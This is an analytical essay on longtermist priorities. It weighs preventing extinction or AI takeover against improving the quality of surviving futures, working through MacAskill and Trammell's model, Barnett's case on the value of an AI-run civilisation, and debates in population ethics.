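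A conscious AI civilisation could still be nearly worthless if it pursued the wrong things. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected to people who think of AIs as our children and are happy to let them inherit the universe. He thought comparing AIs to companies was just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space doing something like maximising profit, and few people would call that a good outcome.

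In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, quotes Christiano's remark and disagrees with it. He argues that total utilitarians have only weak reasons to prefer a human-run future to an AI-run one, because they care whether there are beings whose lives go well, not whether those beings share human preferences.

He notes that leading theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, not by what the mind is made of. He also expects AIs to learn human concepts of value from human writing, even if their preferences don't match ours exactly. A strange goal would not make their lives empty. Someone who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from buying one, and a conscious AI might get the same from making a paperclip.

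Barnett also doubts that humans would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians. Most of the animals people breed are raised for meat, and many people would rather preserve wild habitats than fill the land with computers running happy minds. He expects most people to spend their new wealth on themselves and their families. Conscious AIs would then exist mainly because conscious workers happened to be efficient, and the same would be true in a civilisation run by AIs. He concludes that alignment research might be good, bad or neutral by total utilitarian standards, but that it is much more clearly valuable to someone who cares about people alive today, or about the survival of the human species for its own sake.

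His argument gives more reason to think that an AI civilisation would contain experiences than that those experiences would be good, since efficient workers can be miserable. He also compares what most humans want with what AIs would want, although the best outcomes may depend on a small minority who want to do good and can trade with everyone else. Human civilisation contains such people, but if a takeover left millions of copies of one AI in charge, there might be no minority to trade with, just as there might be none under a dictator.

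To separate the two assumptions, let s be the chance that an AI civilisation contains many sentient beings, and let g be the value of its future if it does, on a scale where a human-run future is worth 1. Suppose its future is worth nothing without sentient beings. Preventing a takeover is then worth 1 − s × g.

| Chance of many sentient beings (s) | Value if there are (g) | Value of preventing a takeover |
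|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 1.5 | −0.20 |

Someone who accepts MacAskill's 80% but shares Christiano's worry about goals should still think nearly everything is lost in a takeover. Only someone optimistic about both sentience and goals should think little is lost. The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that an AI with no experiences creates other beings with good lives, which would make a takeover less bad.

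### A loss to people alive today

Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed assumed that a catastrophe would leave the universe empty. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), Barnett finds this reasonable for a large asteroid, but argues that an AI that destroyed humanity would go on to build its own civilisation. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". The loss would fall on the eight billion people alive today, and he thinks we should weigh it against the lives that faster medical progress could save, not against the 10^23 or more people who might one day live in space.

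He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. A simple count of deaths supports both choices. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by one point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Barnett estimates that during a decade of delay nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die, or nearly 100 million a year. A one-point cut is therefore worth a delay of about ten months, whereas Bostrom calculated that it was worth more than ten million years.

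The difference comes entirely from how one values the AI-run future, and Barnett's conclusion holds only if that future is expected to be almost exactly as good as a human-run one. If it were worse by one part in a billion, the loss out of 10^23 lives would be equivalent to 10^14 lives, more than 10,000 times the present population. Someone can be unsure which future is better without expecting them to be equally good. If they give a 60% chance to the AI-run future being a tenth as good as ours, and a 40% chance to its being equally good, they expect it to be worth 46% as much as ours and should regard a takeover as an enormous loss.

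Barnett also argues, without assuming that the two futures are equally good, that slowing AI down might only postpone a transition to AI control that would happen anyway. Someone who wants a delay for the sake of the far future therefore has to show that it would put civilisation on a permanently better course. This demand is reasonable, and it counts against any delay that nobody uses to make AI safer, but it is a weaker objection to research that would allow humans to stay in control for good.

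Once aliens enter the picture, a takeover can be worse than extinction. Suppose again that aliens would use half of the resources within our reach, that they would use them as well as humans, and that they would share them evenly with whoever they met:

| End state | Value created by Earth's civilisation | Value created by aliens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| AI takeover, AI civilisation 80% as good as ours | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
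| Extinction with no successor on Earth | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI takeover, worthless AI civilisation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On these figures, preventing extinction gains 0.50. Preventing an AI takeover gains 0.75 if the AI civilisation would be worthless, but only 0.15 if it would be 80% as good as ours. The possibility of replacement therefore weakens the case for preventing some catastrophes more than others. Riché thinks that aliens would probably do about as well as humans, but still regards letting a misaligned AI loose as strongly negative.

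### Futures worse than nothing

So far, survival has been treated as having positive value. MacAskill and Trammell assume this in their model, and MacAskill's estimate that survival is worth 5% to 10% of the best feasible future leaves aside futures with enormous suffering. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts two philosophers on whether the good in our future will outweigh the bad. Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking it will, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

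Someone less pessimistic than Benatar could still doubt the value of survival. Suppose survival normally leads to a future worth 1, but has a small probability p of leading to a lasting state worth −b. The expected value of survival is then (1 − p) − p × b, which is negative when p is greater than 1/(1 + b).

| Value of the bad state | Chance of it at which survival is worth nothing |
|---|---|
| −1 | 50% |
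| −10 | 9.1% |
| −100 | 1.0% |
| −1,000 | 0.1% |

If MacAskill is right that a typical surviving future would have only a tenth or a twentieth of the value of the best, b could be large. If the worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good, it is 10 to 20 times as bad as a typical future is good, and a 5% to 9% chance of it would cancel out the value of survival. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, a chance of 0.1% or less would be enough. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, an even smaller chance could be enough. Someone with a lower opinion of the futures we are likely to get should therefore worry more about the terrible ones.

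Such a state might arise in at least two ways. MacAskill argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and such a dictator might torture enemies for entertainment, with no death or rebellion to end it. Suffering could also be a by-product. One symposium participant worried that people may create digital minds to use them, with little regard for how they feel, though concern for other beings has widened over time and may continue to.

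Tyler John gives such outcomes less weight because he expects our descendants to spend only a very small share of their energy on anything that causes suffering, whether deliberately or by accident. But he was less sure about extreme cases, where maximising suffering sounded terrible to him and maximising pleasure did not sound especially wonderful. Anyone who feels similarly should use a large b, and even a small share of energy spent on things that cause suffering may then matter. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* likewise concludes that the expected value of preventing extinction depends mainly on extreme outcomes, which are also the outcomes whose probabilities we know least about.

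If survival has negative expected value, preventing extinction does harm, but improving the future we get if we survive can still do good. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and that civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving. Suppose also that survival has a 2% chance of leading to a state worth −100, and otherwise leads to one worth 1. Survival is then worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so making it one percentage point more likely lowers expected value by about 0.01. But cutting the chance of the terrible state from 2% to 1.9% raises expected value by 0.8 × 0.001 × 101, or about 0.08. If later work cut that chance to 0.5%, survival would be worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, and preventing extinction would do good again.

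Preventing terrible futures is worthwhile whether survival is good or bad on balance, while preventing extinction helps only if survival is good. Preventing terrible futures also makes survival more valuable. Someone who cannot decide whether the future will be good therefore has a reason to work on improving it before working on making survival more likely, provided they can find something that works.

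Surviving might let wiser descendants decide whether humanity should continue, but that option is worth little in the cases that matter most, since whoever runs a terrible future is unlikely to choose to end it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* agrees that the option has little value, but gives other reasons to want humanity to survive. If we die out, animals, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space with worse results than ours. The universe may also already contain a great deal of suffering that our descendants could relieve. For example, if wild animals suffer more than they flourish, human extinction could remove the only species able to help them.

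Replacement also weakens the case for welcoming extinction. If a similar civilisation would replace ours in 75% of cases and face the same dangers, extinction would prevent only a quarter of the expected harm. It would also kill eight billion people, which most moral views would condemn whatever its effects on the far future.

### If creating happy people adds no value

All these comparisons treat each additional happy life as a gain, but Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, said in the symposium that bringing future people into existence does not make things better for their own sake. If they are going to exist, though, he wants their lives to go well.

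On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill billions of people, and the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. But if humanity survives, the number of future beings could be astronomical, and how well their lives go matters. St Jules therefore thinks it better to improve the lives of our descendants than to make sure that we have descendants.

His view strongly favours quality. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the people alive today. Suppose that 10^14 people will live in the future, the expected number that Greaves and colleagues calculated. Making each of their lives 1% better is worth as much as 10^12 whole lives, which is 12,500 times the 80 million saved. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of that improvement would be worth more than the one-point cut in extinction risk.

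MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist. A new law alters when people meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a few generations, the law has replaced one set of people with another, happier set, without making anybody's life better. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. MacAskill added that we could still benefit particular aliens by leaving resources for them, since nothing we do now affects which aliens will exist.

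A strict person-affecting view counts only those who will exist whatever we choose, so it gives almost no weight to future people. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) describes how the philosopher Michael Plant has used such a view to argue for short-run help to long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens or ants. Anyone who accepts this view has no long-term reason to improve the future, and their only reason to prevent extinction is its effects on those now alive.

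St Jules accepted that we are probably not benefiting particular future people, but he pointed to wider views on which it is better that Alice is born than that Bob is, if Alice would have the better life. These views don't imply that it is better that either is born than that neither is. Someone who holds such a view can therefore deny that extra people are a gain and still see a case for improving the future.

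Mogensen thinks that any such view runs into serious trouble. He asks us to compare four outcomes, where the numbers give each person's wellbeing and a dash means that the person never exists:

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

The argument has four steps:

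1. B and C are equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing.
2. D is at least as good as C. The same three people exist in both, and their total wellbeing is 9 in each. Mogensen wrote that D has the higher total, which is a slip, but the argument works with a tie.
3. D is therefore at least as good as B. If B were better than A, D would have to be better than A too.
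4. D differs from A only by the addition of a happy person. If adding happy people is neutral, D is not better than A, so B cannot be better than A either.

But B seems clearly better than A. In A, someone has a life not worth living. In B, that person never exists, and two people with good lives exist instead. Mogensen concludes that adding happy people cannot be neutral.

Lukas Gloor resisted the move from C to D. He said the three people's interests can show that one outcome is better if those people already exist, but if nobody exists yet, there may be no single correct ranking, and which choices are acceptable can depend on the alternatives. For example, a poor couple may reasonably have a child whom they can only just support, but a millionaire who gave a child the same upbringing would be acting badly. St Jules also lets his rankings depend on the available options. Mogensen answered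 that the four outcomes could happen without anybody choosing them, and there would be no options for the ranking to depend on.

St Jules called the example pretty compelling as an argument against a single overall ranking of outcomes. He was willing to give up such a ranking because he thinks ethics is mainly about what is better or worse for particular beings. So Mogensen's argument is powerful against anyone who wants to rank outcomes overall, but it doesn't refute someone who claims only that we have no duty to create happy people. Elliott Thornley disputes that narrower claim in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, arguing that we are required to create people with good lives when all else is equal. If he is right, happy future generations may give us a further reason to prevent extinction.

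Many people who share St Jules's intuition also think it is bad to create miserable lives. If one in 1,000 of 10^14 future people had a life not worth living, there would be 10^11 such lives, more than ten for every person now alive. If happy lives can never make up for them, extinction could be the lesser evil. St Jules mentions versions of the view that avoid this conclusion by letting good lives offset bad ones, without making it good to create happy people.

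Population ethics also affects which kind of AI takeover looks worst. For a total utilitarian, a civilisation of machines that feel nothing loses nearly all the value the future could have had. On St Jules's view, it harms nobody after the present generation, so Barnett would be right that the loss falls mainly on people alive today. A civilisation full of suffering AIs would be far worse on St Jules's view, and just as bad if humans ran it.

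## Comparing the value of a marginal effort

Even if survival is good on balance and additional happy lives are a gain, a donor or researcher still has to decide whether the next pound or hour would do more good by making survival more likely or by making the future better if we survive. In Forethought's supplement to the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Trammell build a simple model of this choice and conclude that work on the quality of the future is at least roughly comparable in priority to work on survival.

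### Deriving the model

MacAskill and Trammell consider only what happens after 2100, because longtermists think nearly all value lies there. Let S be the probability of survival, meaning that nothing happens by 2100 that makes a near-worthless future almost certain. Without survival, the future is worth about zero, so the expected value of the far future is S multiplied by its expected value given survival.

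A civilisation that gets through this century could still collapse in the next. Let L be the chance that it goes on to survive for, say, another billion years, and let F be the expected value of the future if it survives both periods. A civilisation that collapses soon after 2100 misses almost all of the far future, so its value hardly counts. That leaves

S × L × F

If nothing we do now affects L, it multiplies the value of every option by the same number and cannot change their ranking. We can then drop it and compare options by S × F. The model rests on these assumptions:

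- Futures that fail the numerical test for survival are worth so little that we can treat them as worth nothing.
- Every option leaves L the same.
- F is positive, so raising S does good.
- Work that raises S saves futures of average quality.

JackM, a commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), objected that longtermists want a lasting reduction in risk, not just survival for one century, and that we may be much further from achieving that. MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of raising S and of raising F by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He also thinks that the ways to reduce later risk, such as making human decisions wiser, look more like work on F.

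Another commenter, Arepo, thought space settlement was an exception. If each of three settlements has a 10% chance of dying out in some period, and their fates are independent, the chance that all three die out is 0.1%. Building settlements could therefore raise L without making anyone wiser or kinder. But the settlements' fates would not be independent if one hostile AI could reach them all.

### The size of the two problems

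For small changes dS in S and dF in F, existential and trajectory impact together come to about

F × dS + S × dF

The gain from raising one factor depends on the level of the other. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1. Adding one percentage point to S gains 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Adding one percentage point to F gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times as much.

They prefer to compare equal proportional progress on each problem. S is 0.2 short of 1, so closing 1% of that gap raises S by 0.002 and gains 0.0002 in value. F is 0.9 short of 1, so closing 1% of its gap raises F by 0.009 and gains 0.0072. On this measure, the problem of poor futures is 36 times as large as the problem of catastrophe.

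Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* makes the same comparison for a complete solution to each problem. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

The ratio of 36 has a simple general form:

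[S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

If we read F as though it were a probability, this is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. It equals 1 when S and F are the same, so poor futures are the larger problem whenever F is lower than S. The table adds the example to the three pairs of values that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable:

| S | F | Value of one point of F relative to one point of S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in S | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in F | Ratio of these gains |
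|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

In the last row, MacAskill and Trammell give gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801. Both are a hundred times too large because the calculation leaves out the 1%, but the error cancels in the ratio. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on about 100 to allow for their uncertainty.

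Accepting that figure requires a lot of confidence. Suppose someone thinks the three pairs from the supplement are equally likely to be right. Closing 1% of the gap in S then gains 0.00059 on average, and closing 1% of the gap in F gains 0.00736, so the ratio is about 12. Averaging the three ratios would give about 3,400, but one should compare the average gains instead. Nearly all of the value of work on S comes from the first row, where S is low and F is high. The ratio reaches 100 only if one gives that row a probability of about 5% or less.

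Some people would put the risk of catastrophe much higher. Seth Herd, another commenter on MacAskill's post, thought that estimates of AI risk below 10% were implausible given a detailed look at how hard it is to align superhuman AI. Lowering S from 0.8 to 0.5 while leaving F at 0.1 still gives a ratio of 9, so his objection alone does not change which problem is larger. The order reverses only if one also expects survivors to do well. With S at 0.5 and F at 0.9, catastrophe is nine times the larger problem. Someone who thinks that solving alignment would nearly guarantee an excellent future should have numbers like these.

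### What a large gap does not prove

A large gap to the ceiling is not evidence that effort will close it. When S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, closing 1% of the gap adds 0.2 percentage points to S but 0.9 to F. The ratio rises from 8 to 36 only because the comparison counts these gains as equal achievements. But nothing in the model implies that someone who could add 0.2 percentage points to S could instead add 0.9 to F.

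The gap also depends on where one puts the ceiling, which MacAskill and Trammell set at the 99.99th percentile of possible futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model with five independent factors makes it possible to see how much this matters. Moving the ceiling leaves all the futures exactly as they were, but it changes F and the ratio:

| Future that counts as 100% | F | Scale of poor futures relative to catastrophe, if S is 0.8 |
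|---|---|---|
| Better than 99% of futures | 11% | 32 |
| Better than 99.9% | 6.5% | 57 |
| Better than 99.99% | 4.9% | 78 |

A reform that improves the average surviving future by a fixed amount does the same good however high the ceiling is, and so does a vaccine programme that prevents a fixed share of catastrophes. The ceiling changes only what "1% of the problem" means. If it is higher, solving 1% of the problem of poor futures requires a larger improvement, which is presumably harder to achieve.

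The ceiling for F is also further from anything people could achieve. We can at least imagine a century in which nothing could cause a catastrophe, which would put S at 100%. For F to reach 100%, surviving futures would have to be as good, on average, as one that we now expect to be better than 9,999 out of 10,000. The 72% figure therefore measures how much value is missing, and only a small part of it may be recoverable.

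### Which worlds get saved

The model treats the futures we rescue from catastrophe as typical. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) argues that they may be worse than average. Suppose we don't know whether human psychology allows lasting peace. If it does, the future will be very good. If it doesn't, people will go on fighting and torturing one another for as long as they exist. A world war is much more likely to end civilisation in the second case, so someone who prevents one has probably saved a violent world. Trammell compared such a war to a fuse in a house, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn". An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average one.

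MacAskill and Trammell put numbers on the idea. The world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Averaging the two gives an F of 10% and a risk of 20%. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not stopped it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run is

(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 ÷ 0.20 = 95%

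The expected value of F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed.

The drop is slightly larger if we use the model's definition of F, which is the value of the future given survival. Well-run worlds survive more often, so they make up 61% of surviving worlds, and F is about 12% before we learn anything. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a sixth of what the model implies.

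But the size of the adjustment depends on how the work reduces risk. The 1.9% applies to work that prevents the same share of catastrophes in both worlds, and therefore many more of them in the badly run one. If a project instead cut the risk by one percentage point in each world, half of the futures it saved would be well run, and the average value of all the futures it saved would be 10%. The only adjustment needed would then be the small one for the definition of F.

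Commenters on MacAskill's post doubted that dangerous worlds are usually worse ones. Larks pointed out that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so a world under a single ruler might be safer but have a worse future. MacAskill agreed about the past but doubted that the pattern would continue. Free societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, an advantage they may lose once AI does the research.

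Ben West said his estimate of the risk depended on technical matters, such as how hard alignment is, that seem to have little to do with how good a surviving civilisation would be. MacAskill replied that we have to assume our action made the difference. In that case, alignment was possible but nobody else would have done what was needed, which suggests a world in considerable disorder.

This reply is stronger for easy, obvious precautions than for difficult research. If people would have died because nobody bothered to screen orders of synthetic DNA, their institutions were probably bad. We learn much less about how well a society would have used the stars if one more researcher solved a problem that hundreds of competent people had found hard.

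The adjustment can also go the other way. MacAskill and Trammell note that we don't know how much capability an ideal algorithm could get from a given amount of computation. If it's a lot, AI may become dangerous more suddenly, which raises the risk of takeover. But the best possible minds would also produce more value from the same computers, so a good future would be better. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If algorithms can become very efficient, the risk is 30% and F is 15%. If they can't, the risk is 10% and F is 5%. Given that an effort prevents a catastrophe, the efficient case is three times as likely as the other, so the expected value of F rises from 10% to 12.5%. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker than the first, because neither link is clearly strong, but they call the matter debatable.

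Nobody has measured any of these correlations. The argument is more useful for comparing ways to prevent catastrophe than for comparing survival with quality. One commenter on Trammell's essay expected the argument to favour work on AI over work on nuclear war. Another said they often used the reasoning but were not sure it had ever led them to a useful conclusion.

### Neglectedness and willingness to pay

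To get from the size of a problem to the value of working on it, MacAskill and Trammell use a formula from Cotton-Barratt. The good that one more hour of work does is the product of three things:

- scale, or the good done by solving 1% of the problem
- tractability, or the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in total work on it
- neglectedness, or the percentage by which one more hour increases that total

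An extra hour of work adds a larger percentage to a small field than to a large one, so neglected problems score higher. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as preventing catastrophe, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say the two differences roughly cancel out.

The result depends on these two guesses, neither of which comes from data. At their extremes, they could together make work on F anywhere from a tenth to ten times as valuable as its scale alone would imply. If they cancelled exactly and F's scale were 100 times that of S, work on F would be 100 times as valuable as work on S. MacAskill and Trammell claim much less. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill explains that doubts about tractability stop him from being confident that work on F comes first.

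The guess about neglectedness has some support. *The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026), an essay by an employee of Forethought, estimates that about ten people work specifically on raising the odds of a near-best future in the very long run. Many more work on alignment and biosecurity. However, plenty of people who have never heard of longtermism resist dictatorship or campaign for animals, and some of this work may improve the long-term future. MacAskill and Trammell accept that many people want to prevent authoritarian rule, but argue that we should compare the best neglected tasks within each area, such as preventing military coups that use AI.

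MacAskill and Trammell also expect the difference in neglectedness to grow, because people badly want to survive, while hardly anyone cares as much about putting distant galaxies to their best use. US government agencies estimate how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death and express it as the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 workers would each give up $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure the agencies use. Reducing everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $10,000 to each person, or about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. MacAskill and Trammell say "over $1 trillion". They don't expect the country to spend that much, but they think clear evidence of danger would turn part of this willingness to pay into actual spending.

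Several people objected to this use of the figure during the EA Forum's 2025 debate. In *The Value of a Statistical Life is not a good metric* (2025), Chris Clay compared the US Department of Transportation's $13.2 million per life with the average fine for a workplace death, about $12,000. He concluded that the official figure reflects neither government spending nor public attitudes. But a fine is a punishment, not a price that anyone paid to prevent the death, which weakens the comparison. A commenter made a better comparison with Britain's health service, which will spend around $50,000 on an extra year of healthy life. That suggests about $3 million for a whole life.

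In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium*, another participant said that agencies designed the value of a statistical life for far smaller trade-offs and that it makes little sense outside them. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) describes it as a measure of the value of changes in mortality risk, usually to workers, and argues that overlooked flaws make many of its uses questionable, even in ordinary regulation. Most workers face a risk of less than one in 1,000 in a year. Extending the calculation to a ten-percentage-point change in risk gives $1 million per person, which most people could not pay.

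But the argument does not need a precise figure, because even at $3 million per life, Americans would be willing to pay about $1 trillion. It is harder to know whether people will act on what they want. Rohin Shah, commenting on MacAskill's post, pointed out that ageing has killed nearly everyone who escaped other causes of death, yet people spend more on their local sports teams than on research to stop it. He considers failures of foresight normal. MacAskill replied that people care far more about dying in the next ten years than about dying eventually, so for existential risk to be high, many people would have to fail badly at pursuing their own interests.

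David Mathers thought that work on survival could stay neglected without such a failure, even though everybody wants to survive. If a company stops a dangerous project, a rival may carry on, so each can act reasonably while together they endanger everyone. People's willingness to pay for safety also does little good if nobody can collect the money and enforce the precautions. The gap in neglectedness therefore might not grow as MacAskill and Trammell expect.

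The same evidence is also relevant to tractability, as they acknowledge. If people want to survive but don't know how great the danger is, telling them may be enough to make them act. It is harder to win support from people who don't care about a problem, and harder still if solving it would leave them worse off. For example, owners of digital minds may oppose giving those minds rights.

### Whether anyone can improve the future

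Manheim argued against tractability in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He argued that we know the likely sources of existential risk and have some idea of how to reduce them, at least by not creating them. The futures in which we survive are open-ended and poorly mapped, and we have little evidence about how to guide a complex society over centuries and no single thing to adjust. He thought most attempts would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and that we are unlikely to know how probable each future is.

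His point about direction matters because doubt about whether a project will help or harm can greatly reduce its expected value. Suppose a project has a probability q of improving the future by some amount and otherwise makes it worse by the same amount. Its expected effect is 2q − 1 times that amount. If we are 55% confident that it will help, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if we were certain. If we are 50.5% confident, it is a hundredth. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. If work on survival reliably helps and the two are otherwise equally easy, these confidence levels would produce about the same gap. Someone as doubtful as Manheim could easily rate work on F as even less tractable.

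Work on survival is not so reliable either. Nuño Sempere observed that the review of extinction risks Manheim relied on calls them historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, and says this creates deep uncertainty. Nobody can check how often a precaution has prevented extinction. The evidence for the two kinds of work does differ for well-understood threats such as asteroids, but it differs much less for AI takeover.

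Nick Laing replied to Manheim by listing the abolition of slavery, votes for women and bans on poison gas as deliberate changes that made the future better. He noted that campaigners mostly won these by changing laws and customs in their own time, and he saw no clear way to improve the far future by other means. His examples show that people can identify changes that would be improvements and bring them about, but not that the effects will last for millions of years, which depends on some later lock-in.

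Tyler John argued that AI could supply the permanence, if people can build powerful agents with stable goals that they understand. Manheim answered that building such agents is the aim of alignment research, which most people would classify as preventing existential risk. This is a fair point about labels, but someone would still have to choose the agents' goals, and a better choice would raise F.

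MacAskill and Trammell give a general reason to doubt that tractability is extremely low. They assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort solves the same share of a problem. Suppose a doubling solves 10% of an ordinary problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much work. For a problem 100 times less tractable, solving 10% takes 100 doublings, or about 10^30 times as much work, which is impossible. So at the pessimistic end of their range, most of the gap in F is beyond reach. But a field of ten people needs only ten more to double, so the next few recruits might still do a worthwhile amount of good.

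They also think that, when little is known, expected tractability cannot be very low. If there is a 10% chance that improving the future is as tractable as preventing catastrophe, and otherwise it is hopeless, its expected tractability is a tenth that of preventing catastrophe. This supports a small investment to find out which is true, and a large one only if the early results are encouraging.

They find the history of AI safety most persuasive. About a decade ago, there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover, and both were sceptical that anyone could make progress. Now dozens of organisations work on it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the world was any safer as a result. The argument is weak on this point, because more jobs and donations show that a field can absorb effort, not that the effort reduces the risk. They also chose AI safety as an example because it grew,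 and fields that looked hopeless and stayed hopeless would be less well known.

AI safety took many years to grow, which may count against the newer field. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell said that work on F looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. If METR's late-2026 estimate that AI has already helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic is right, a field that needs a decade to mature may be too late to influence the most important decisions.

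Some of those decisions, such as how to divide up distant star systems, would come after most of the danger of takeover. Another newsletter reader therefore suggested reducing existential risk first and turning to quality once the world is safer. MacAskill accepted this only if people would take up the postponed work later, and he thinks the argument for waiting is usually overstated. Future researchers will have far more capable AI, which makes early work less valuable. But even if early work lost 90% of its value for this reason, the rest could still be large, and some opportunities will close early.

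### Judgement calls and overlapping projects

In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), Jim Buhler argues that nobody can decide whether reducing existential risk is good in the long run without weighing many considerations by intuition, including what aliens might do and what we may have overlooked. Evolution may have favoured people who feel optimistic about humanity's future, because they had more children. If so, optimistic intuitions could be widespread even if they are unreliable.

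The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that if we gave up every belief that depends on judgement, we could not even believe in the external world. Buhler said he was asking only whether these particular judgements are reliable. Another commenter pointed out that many people see nothing good in creating extra happy lives, which is surprising if evolution selected for the opposite view. There is no direct evidence that evolution selected for beliefs about the far future.

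Buhler's argument applies both to reducing existential risk and to changes that aim at a larger future, so it gives no reason to prefer survival. In the model, it is a reason to doubt that F is positive. Most ways of raising F rely on judgements about what is good, and those judgements could be biased too.

A more practical objection is that few projects affect only one of the two factors. In the discussion of Manheim's essay, Riché pointed out that alignment research and AI governance can each prevent disaster and improve what follows. He added that it is inconsistent to say both that the two aims call for the same projects and that one is far more tractable. If this is right, asking which aim should get the next pound is often the wrong question.

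The formula for small changes still helps with such projects. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising F by an eighth of a point is worth as much as raising S by one point. So a project that adds one point to S and a quarter of a point to F gets two-thirds of its value from F, even though most people would call it survival work. A safety measure that adds one point to S but takes a quarter of a point from F does net harm. Someone choosing between two safety projects might therefore learn more from their side effects on F than from small differences in how well they prevent catastrophe.

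Aiming at the very best futures can also conflict with steady improvement. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a reader named Rafael compared society to a ship in unfamiliar waters. He would rather improve the ship so that it reliably moves to better places than set course for an island it will probably never reach. Moorhouse agreed that the plan most likely to produce a great future could be worse in expectation than a less ambitious one, for instance if it concentrated all power in the hope that whoever held it would choose well. He hopes the two approaches will mostly lead to the same actions, since both give reasons to avoid concentrating power.

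F is an average over the futures in which we survive, so both approaches can raise it. Raising the chance of the best future by one percentage point, at the expense of a worthless one, adds as much to F as improving every future in which we survive by one percent of the best future's value. Neither MacAskill and Trammell's model nor the distance between F and its maximum is a reason to prefer a small chance of the best future over improving the future we get.

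### Two sets of numbers

*The case for trying to make good futures better* contains one of the few explicit guesses about what effort could achieve. Its author would not be surprised if a concerted research effort raised the odds of a near-best future by a few percentage points. In the essay's example, there is a 10% chance of extinction, surviving civilisation has a 10% chance of a near-best future, and all other surviving futures are worth 1% as much. The essay says that the risk of extinction reduces expected value as much as lowering the odds of a near-best future by 1.9 percentage points would. The correct figure is about 1.2 points, because F, the expected value of the future given survival, is 0.109. Removing the risk therefore gains 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.0109, while each point of near-best odds is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0089. The correction strengthens the essay's case. Raising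 the odds by three points would be worth almost two and a half times as much as removing all risk of extinction, but the essay offers no evidence that such a large change is possible.

To see how much depends on such guesses, we can multiply scale, neglectedness and tractability under two sets of assumptions. Both take their values for S and F from MacAskill and Trammell's table, and both stay within their ranges for the other factors:

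| Work on F relative to work on S | Sceptical | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| S and F | 0.65 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Scale | 1.9 | 361 |
| Adjustment for which worlds get saved | 1 | 5 |
| Neglectedness | 10 | 100 |
| Tractability | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| Value of the next hour of work | 0.19 | About 18,000 |

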